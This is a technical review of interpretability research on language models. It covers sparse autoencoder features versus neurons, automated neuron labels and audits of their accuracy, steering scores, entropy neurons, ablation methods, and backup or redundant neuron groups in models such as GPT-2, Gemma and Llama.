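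Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature fired for both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The researchers could also use features to steer the model.

These features still only approximate what the network does. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers who trace a behaviour through SAE features often have to include this remainder as an error term that nobody can interpret. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

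Bağcı and colleagues avoid reconstruction error by splitting the network's existing units. They take the inputs that most strongly activate a unit and calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to the activation. If dogs and oceans activate the unit through different earlier units, the researchers replace it with subunits that divide its incoming weights. The subunits' values always add up to the original unit's value, so the network's output doesn't change. However, the method defines the subunits from the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, so it could miss a theme that activates the unit only weakly.

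The sparsity penalty also has side effects. In a larger autoencoder, a broad feature such as "math" can split into narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry", so the size the researcher chooses partly determines what counts as one unit. A narrow feature can also absorb part of a broad one, so that the "math" feature doesn't fire on algebra. Suppose the network represents math as (1, 0) and algebra as (0, 1), so that a passage about algebra, which contains both, gives (1, 1). A "math" feature and an "algebra" feature can rebuild this perfectly at a penalty of 2. A single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 1.41, rebuilds it just as well at a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favors an "algebra" feature that already includes math, which makes the "math" feature unnecessary for this passage.

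There may also be no single correct set of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this with transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that learn to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other. The number of matches was 9,800 out of 32,000 features (about 31%) in the smaller transcoders, but only 22,000 out of a million (about 2%) in the larger ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that functional behaviour in SAEs does not guarantee reproducible features.

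Of the features that did recur, 78% in the smaller pair of transcoders and 48% in the larger pair closely followed a single neuron in both their incoming and outgoing weights. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

### The case for neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons had looked worse than SAE features partly because earlier comparisons used the wrong numbers. In a language model, a block of neurons multiplies each activation by that neuron's outgoing weights and adds up the results to produce its output. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of this output as the neurons, while Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves. This change alone made circuits, the sets of units that account for a behaviour, about 100 times smaller. They suspect that activations are better units because the nonlinearity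 acts on each one separately, which makes features more likely to line up with them.

Arora and colleagues also changed the method for choosing neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's effect by averaging the gradient at several points between its values on two inputs. These estimates can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which simplifies the model by replacing each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the input in question. RelP then needs only one gradient calculation. They used the simplified model only to choose neurons, which they then tested in the original model.

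The test used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. The researchers set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

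where $m_{\text{full}}$ is the preference of the intact model and $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference with all neurons at their averages. If these are 4 and 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and keeping the others, which should leave a score near 0. With about 200 neurons, out of nearly 460,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, both scores were almost perfect. A circuit made of SAE features needed about as many units.

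Neurons in a small circuit can have more than one function. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 would be a perfect one-neuron circuit on a test set with cats but no cars or violins. Subject–verb agreement is also a narrow and very common task. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for small groups of neurons across millions of ordinary prompts, and could account for a single layer's contribution in only 10.3% of new prompts.

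Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect, chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted these by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that matched their labels.

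The "state" group did not change the top answer, even though its six neurons had relevant descriptions, including one about statehood, and large estimated effects. Other parts of the network may supply the same information, or the group's effect may be too small to change the top answer. The labels of the successful groups also required some interpretation. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'".

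A single neuron from the "say a capital" group had a more general effect. Arora and colleagues steered it on 50 questions of this kind, and on most of them they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

Cammarata makes the much broader claim that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and other researchers found a circuit in Inception V1 where a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do.

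The retraining experiments are stronger evidence. In the original Inception V1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, those versions should instead have had the most neurons that respond to unrelated things.

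Cammarata's figures for language models are preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on how weak an activation has to be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

That second choice matters for the cat-and-car neuron too. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The same article reports strong doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

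Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They grouped each neuron's activations by computational role, based on which earlier neurons cause the activation and how later neurons use it. They found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

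The researchers also wrote descriptions of neurons and tested whether these could predict activations. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description that names only the general topic could do well. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

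Most of this evidence concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend that focus by showing that weak activations matter little. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each input to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, and a neuron had most of its effect when its activation was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. In ResNet-50, by contrast, Oikarinen and Weng found that the top tenth of pictures accounted for less than a third of a unit's impact. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies measured effects, but a description based on strong activations may also cover more of what a unit does in a modern language model than in an older vision network.

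The choice of network could also explain a result that favours principal components over individual neurons. Principal components are the mixtures of neurons that capture the most variation in a layer's activations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in AlexNet, the most important principal components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people found them easier to interpret.

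Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the running total between layers, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. Linsefors thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, neurons could be good units, even though researchers would still need another method to untangle the running total, which Templeton and colleagues studied.

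Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a language model could tell one unit's activating examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activation range, but clearly worse when they came from the whole range. Transcoders were also much better at finding specific two-word phrases. For about 76% of 1,500 phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons.

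Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found no dedicated "red" neuron in the layer they examined. Three polysemantic neurons were active instead. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons each, and some of these responded only to red. They regard this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that a learned set of features can separate their meanings, but they are unsure whether the original model uses those features.

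## Does a label written from inputs predict the effect on outputs?

A language model has far too many units, whether neurons or learned features, for people to label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

GPT-4 reads passages in which a neuron fires strongly, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short label such as "days of the week". It then uses the label, without seeing the activations, to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token of a set of passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

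The procedure doesn't use the model's output, so even a perfect score would only show that the label describes when the neuron fires. People who use the labels may also want them to predict how the neuron affects the output. For example, someone who wanted to edit how a model handles years might search for neurons labelled "years" and change those.

### An audit of the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 labels drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 (about 0.6% of all the labels) that scored at least 0.8. They read each label as a prediction that the neuron activates on every phrase that fits the label and on nothing else.

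To find phrases that fit a label but don't activate the neuron, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To find text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for activating text and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit. When they checked the sentences by hand, over 95% were valid.

About 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron (a precision of 0.64), and the label fitted half of the phrases that activated the neuron (a recall of 0.50). The combined precision and recall score was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons.

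The neuron labelled "days of the week" also fires for "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", but not for some days of the week that don't follow it. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responds about as strongly to big changes as to small ones.

How can a label with such errors score above 0.8? GPT-4's score comes from only ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000", and that GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The label correctly predicts the five strong passages, which all contain "2000". The mistake becomes visible only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages contain it, the probability of that is

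$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For one passage in a thousand, this chance is 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is wrong. Omissions can also go undetected. If a neuron also fires for "Google", but less strongly than for "Wednesday", neither the five strongest passages nor five random ones are likely to include "Google".

In the audited sample, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the accuracy that Huang and colleagues measured. All of the GPT-4 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and this narrow range limits how strong a correlation could be. Even so, users can't pick out the reliable labels by choosing the highest scores.

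The audit counts any activation above zero, however weak. Tigges and colleagues found that weak activations matter little in a newer model, so a label might omit them without much loss, which could explain some of the low recall. The low threshold can't explain the low precision, because it makes a phrase that fits the label more likely to count as activating the neuron.

The labels are also hard to test because they are vague. For example, it is unclear whether a neuron labeled "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify how broadly they apply.

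### Swapping one year for another

Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the labels identify neurons that affect the output. In their example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron passes the year in the prompt to the rest of the model, replacing its activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". If the model still answers "2024", the neuron doesn't pass on the year in this task, whatever its label.

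They ran tests of this kind on GPT-2 XL for six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. In one task, the model had to name a country's capital. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so they swapped groups. They ranked the neurons in one layer or several consecutive layers in three ways: by the score of a label that mentioned the concept, by how much more the neuron fired on words for the concept than on other words in the prompts, and at random. For each ranking, they swapped a growing percentage of neurons and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

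On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by label worked about as well as editing neurons chosen at random. For numbers, choosing by label worked better than choosing at random, but much worse than choosing by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect.

The activation-based ranking succeeded even though it also used no information about outputs, so some correlates do track function, at least when researchers measure them on the words that matter for the task. Part of its advantage comes from the test itself, because swapping has no effect on a neuron that is inactive on both prompts. The ranking also succeeded for hundreds of neurons swapped together, and most clearly in the first layer, where activations still depend closely on the individual word.

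### Labels written from the output

If a label is supposed to predict an effect on the output, an obvious remedy is to write it from the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. A language model's last step multiplies the running total by a matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding, to obtain a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The cheaper method applies this step to the unit's own direction $v$:

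$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before the unembedding. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens the unit would promote if its contribution went straight to the output. A language model reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a label. This method needs no dataset, but it ignores what later layers do. The other method fixes the unit at a high activation while the model processes 32 random prompts, then lists the tokens whose logits change most on average.

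They tested each label against the unit's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, they steered the model with the unit and, separately, with two random units. A judge model then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

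Across SAE features and neurons from several models, labels written from strongly activating examples did better on the input test, while labels written from outputs did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each test.

They also compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. The labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, as with a feature that fires on references to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation.

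Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired on the dataset behind a public catalogue, and built prompts from the tokens that these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the MLP layers. Most of the features that fired needed only a start-of-text marker and one token. That isn't much like ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that these features normally fire.

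Training a labeller only on inputs has also improved its labels' scores on the output test. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to label features. The model wrote several labels for each feature, another model wrote texts to fit each label, and the researchers trained the labeller to prefer labels whose texts activated the feature strongly. On two layers of Gemma 2 9B, its labels passed the input test for 77% and 84% of features, compared with 63% and 70% for the catalogue's default labels. They passed the output test for 71% and 72% of features, compared with 63% and 57% for the default labels.

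This labeller may have learned something about the output from the feature's direction, which it receives as part of its input and which is also what the feature adds to the running total. Its results therefore don't establish that a more accurate input label predicts the output better. In one layer of the larger Gemma 2 27B, its labels passed the output test for only 38% of features, barely above chance.

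### Features for reading and features for writing

Catalogues of features matter most to people who want to steer a model, because they need a unit that will produce the concept in its label. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes two scores for predicting whether steering with a feature will work. Both start from the list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that rank highest when we apply the unembedding to the feature's direction.

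The input score is based on the token with the highest activation in each sentence that strongly activates the feature. It is the share of these tokens that also appear in $\ell$. A feature with a low input score can still have a clear trigger, but that trigger differs from the tokens the feature promotes.

The output score comes from an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once normally and once with the feature strongly amplified. Each time, the researchers take the highest-ranked token from $\ell$, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ among the $|V|$ tokens of the vocabulary, and calculate

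$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

A feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it makes the model continue "She saw" with a description of a girl whose hair is a mess. A feature in layer 8 has "primary" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost 0. Amplifying it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Its label might well be correct, but the feature signals that the word is present rather than making the model produce it.

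Few features score high on both measures. In the first half of the network, input scores are high and output scores are close to zero, while in the last third the reverse is true. Features in between tend to score low on both. Even features that score high on both can have unexpected effects. For example, one has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it fills the text with "lenses".

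Arad and colleagues tested their selection method on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered texts for whether they include the concept, read fluently and follow the instruction. It had found SAE features to be poor tools for steering. The ratings for two layers of Gemma 2 9B were:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
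| Only those with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns from examples of the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own rerun, filtering multiplied the rating by 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. Filtering also drops the concepts for which no feature passes, while the other methods are applied to every concept. Choosing features by their effect did help in these results, but less than the reported improvement suggests, and asking the model directly worked better still.

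### Effects that no list of words describes

All these labels, whether written from inputs or outputs, work only if a unit's role can be expressed as a topic or a set of words. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons whose role can't be expressed this way. These "entropy neurons" are in the last layer and have unusually large outgoing weights, yet they add almost nothing to any particular logit.

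Entropy neurons act through the rescaling step before the unembedding. This step divides the running total by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its entries are spread. An entropy neuron writes in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so its contribution doesn't favour any token. But it increases the standard deviation, so all the logits shrink together.

Suppose three possible next words have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The same word is still the most likely, but its probability is much lower.

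Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this mechanism in GPT-2 Small by setting each neuron to its average, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference to the effect on the loss for 100 random neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons and removed most of the effect for some of them. They also found such neurons in several other models, with up to seven billion parameters.

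One of the six, neuron 2378, is especially active when a text repeats itself. The researchers gave the model passages of 100 tokens twice in a row. In the second copy, the model can predict each token by looking back at the first, so it becomes very confident. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average for the first copy, the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron's effect makes correct predictions slightly worse and confident errors less severe.

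An automatic label for this neuron might be "repeated text", which fairly describes one thing that activates it. The neuron makes the model less sure of the copy, but a reader would probably guess from the label that it helps the model to copy. Listing the tokens that the neuron promotes wouldn't correct this mistake, since it hardly promotes one token over another.

We can also misjudge a neuron's effect by reading its output weights. Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M pushes predictions toward the general frequencies of words, even though it suppresses common words and promotes rare ones. The model already predicts common words more often than their frequencies justify, so suppressing them corrects this bias.

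### Reading both ends from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to infer a feature's role from its weights alone and then check the predictions by ablation. An SAE feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the running total. They compare the first direction with the model's representations of input words to predict which words should activate the feature, and apply the unembedding to the second to predict which words it should promote. They also calculate how the second direction would affect the next layer's attention, the process by which each token draws information from earlier ones.

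They count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-ranked tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if a few tokens dominate the ranking. Based on the tokens they promote, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic. The researchers set the cutoffs at the median of one chosen layer, so these percentages are more useful for comparing layers than for counting meaningful features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share based on promoted tokens rose from near zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. The share based on the tokens that activate a feature fell in later layers, much as Arad and colleagues found in Gemma.

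To test the predictions, Liu and Deng removed semantic features on the prompts that activated them most. They compared each with a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same token. Removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its top-ranked word more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features.

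The attention results matter more for features that have no readable label. Some features strongly affect which earlier tokens the current token attends to. Removing one of these changed the attention pattern at that token by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature. Other features affect how much attention a token receives from later ones, with a ratio of 9 to 37. A feature can have these effects without a recognizable word at its input or output. However, the tests cover only the next layer and the prompts on which a feature is most active, where its effects are likely to be largest.

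### Testing the link between input and output

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the whole task to DAFI, a language model agent that can run its own experiments. For each feature, DAFI proposes one hypothesis about what activates the feature, one about what the feature promotes, and one about how the two are connected. It then tests the hypotheses and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds.

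For the input hypothesis, DAFI has to find texts that activate the feature and closely related texts that don't, so overly broad labels fail. For the output hypothesis, it amplifies the feature in contexts where it is naturally active. A description scores higher for covering tokens that become more likely and lower for covering tokens that become less likely. A judge model rates the connection from 1 to 5.

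On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% on inputs, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that tests only activations. DAFI scored 66.7% on outputs, compared with 27.8% for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' second method. The average rating for the connection was 4.0.

The researchers then looked at 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both what activates them and how they affect the output. The two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29.3% of the features. For another 63.7%, the meanings were different but related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. The descriptions of the other 7% had no apparent connection, as with a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

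The descriptions of the two ends rest on measured activations and interventions, but the connection between them is partly interpretation. A judge can probably find a plausible link between most pairs of topics, whether or not the model uses it. Two researchers rated 40 of the connections without seeing the judge's scores, and they agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions in 95% and 92.5% of cases. This shows that people find the same links convincing, but it doesn't test whether the model uses them.

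There is some evidence that the fuller descriptions are useful. A language model used DAFI's results to choose which features to steer with from 500 concept-feature pairs in AxBench. Averaged over stricter and looser selections, the steered texts scored 23.2% higher than with no selection and 30.5% higher than with selection by Arad and colleagues' output score. These figures imply that selecting by output score did slightly worse here than not selecting at all. The experiment used the smaller Gemma 2 2B, so the benefit that Arad and colleagues found may depend on the model.

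### One feature, many effects

An output label also assumes that the unit has much the same effect each time it fires. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same SAE feature in up to 64 contexts and recording how all the logits changed. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes in context $i$, the average similarity over $n$ contexts is

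$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A cosine near 1 means that removing the feature shifts the output in nearly the same direction in each context. If removing it lowers only "apple" in one context and only "car" in another, the cosine between the two effects is 0. The researchers also checked for looser patterns, such as effects that vary across contexts but stay within a few directions.

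One study examined one layer of Gemma 2 2B with three types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). Some features were active in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. In one task, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Yet of 239 such features, counted across tasks and SAEs, only three had effects in a consistent direction, and three more had effects that stayed within a few directions. The effects of the rest were scattered or fitted none of these patterns.

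We would expect this of a feature that helps with copying, because the word to be copied keeps changing. No list of promoted words could describe the feature correctly, but "helps to copy the next word" might. The effects of individual features don't establish that description, because the accuracy test removed whole groups of features.

Even features for stored facts, such as which country a city is in, rarely had one consistent effect, though they seem better suited to a fixed output label. Hoang and colleagues had enough data to analyse 10,632 of these features across the three SAEs. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% had effects with a simple structure, but that structure usually involved several directions. Only 25 features had effects in a single consistent direction. The effect of a feature with a clear topic can still depend on the sentence around it. For example, removing a feature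 for France might make other countries more likely in one sentence and change the expected language in another.

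## What does removing a unit show, and when does it mislead?

Most of the causal evidence so far comes from removing units. But later components of the network still need a number in place of the removed unit's activation. The experimenter has to choose that number, and the measured damage depends on the choice as well as on the unit.

### Four ways to remove a unit

Researchers usually replace a unit's activation with zero (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation), or its value on another input drawn at random (resample ablation). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least harms performance on the task. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

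Suppose that a unit adds its activation directly to the network's output, and that its activation is 4, 5 or 9 on three equally common inputs. If we measure damage as the average distance between the altered output and the original one, the four methods disagree:

| Method | Replacement | Damage | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | Does the network need this unit's output, including any constant part? |
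| Mean | 6 | 2 | Does it matter that the activation varies around its usual level? |
| Resample | 4, 5 or 9 at random | 2.22 | Does it matter that the activation comes from this input? |
| Optimal | 5 | 1.67 | How well could the network do if the unit told it nothing about the input? |

Zero ablation gives by far the highest figure because the unit always contributes at least 4, and the network loses that constant part too.

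Li and Janson divide the damage from removing a unit into deletion, where later components lose information about the input, and spoofing, where the replacement value gives them false information. For example, the replacement might make a picture of a cat look like a husky, or contradict what other units indicate. Only deletion reflects what the unit contributed. The damage from resampling is an average over several constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. The damage from zero or mean ablation can't be lower either. With all three methods, any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

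The excess can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So on this task, at least two thirds of the damage typically measured by the other three methods came from the replacement value.

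Optimal ablation can also overlook a unit that the network needs. In the husky network, the best constant for $u_4$ is its usual value of 0.1, so optimal ablation causes no damage, but setting $u_4$ to zero makes the network miss every husky. Comparing two ablation methods can reveal constants that a network depends on. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation in this way.

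The choice of ablation method also affects how many components seem to matter. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation, possibly because zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb later components that do matter.

### Why a null result doesn't show that a unit is idle

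A unit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour remains when we keep the unit and remove its peers. Patching tests sufficiency in a related way, by checking whether copying in one unit's value from another input is enough to change the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, tests necessity by copying a value from a bad example into a good one, and sufficiency by copying from the good one into the bad one.

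These tests can give opposite results for the same unit. In the husky network, $u_2$ passes the patching test for sufficiency but fails the test for necessity. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this can be true of every unit in a group.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions on neural networks will systematically miss such causes, because removing one leaves the others to produce the effect.

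Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup unit can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one in the intact network, with the same activations, gradients and lack of effect when removed. On husky pictures, $u_2$ is such a backup and $u_1$ is irrelevant. The difference appears only after we remove $u_3$, when removing $u_2$ as well has an effect but removing $u_1$ still does not.

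They showed this in GPT-2 Small with sentences about Mary and John like the one above. Three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, normally help the model write the right name. The model prefers that name over the other by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads changes this by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

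To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measured each remaining head's effect with and without the three main heads in place, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the main heads were removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the ranking scored only about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the three main heads. The method requires the experimenter to know which components to remove first.

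### Six neurons for a vowel

Shilov and colleagues, at Goodfire, tested necessity and sufficiency on a much larger scale in Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated which neurons mattered on each of ten million prompts and grouped neurons that kept appearing together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but removing the six neurons changes it to "crucial".

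They measured the effect of each intervention by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to the next token $w$, and $q(w)$ is the probability after the intervention. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. Suppose the intact model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.05 if the altered model gives them 0.78 and 0.22, and about 4.9 if it gives them 0.003 and 0.997.

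The results for 8,000 prompts ending in "an" were close to these two extremes:

| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
| All 86,016 except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

The "always on" neurons are those the method ranks as important on more than a fifth of all prompts, whatever the topic. Removing six random neurons made almost no difference on most prompts.

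As a group, the six neurons are necessary, and within their layers they are very nearly sufficient. Oddly, removing them alone does more damage than removing them along with almost everything else in those layers, possibly because the remaining neurons make the wrong words more likely when nothing counteracts them.

The six neurons were sufficient to produce "essential" only with support from the rest of the network. The attention heads and the neurons in the other 26 layers were still working, and the researchers intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

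Next, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts for which the group had passed both tests. They started with everything removed from the six layers except the group and the "always on" neurons. In their notation, L14:11888 is neuron 11888 in layer 14.

| Group members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
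| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888 alone | 0.68 |
| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron L14:11888 restores most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing it from the full group of six changes almost nothing. An experimenter who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another.

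The single-removal figures come from a network that had already lost the neurons' peers. In the intact model, those peers might provide even more backup, or they might interfere.

Other groups are more fragile. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy something from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta" in a passage about malware. Removing L23:6134 from this group raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so here a single removal would have revealed the neuron's importance. We can't tell from a group's size or sparsity whether it is fragile.

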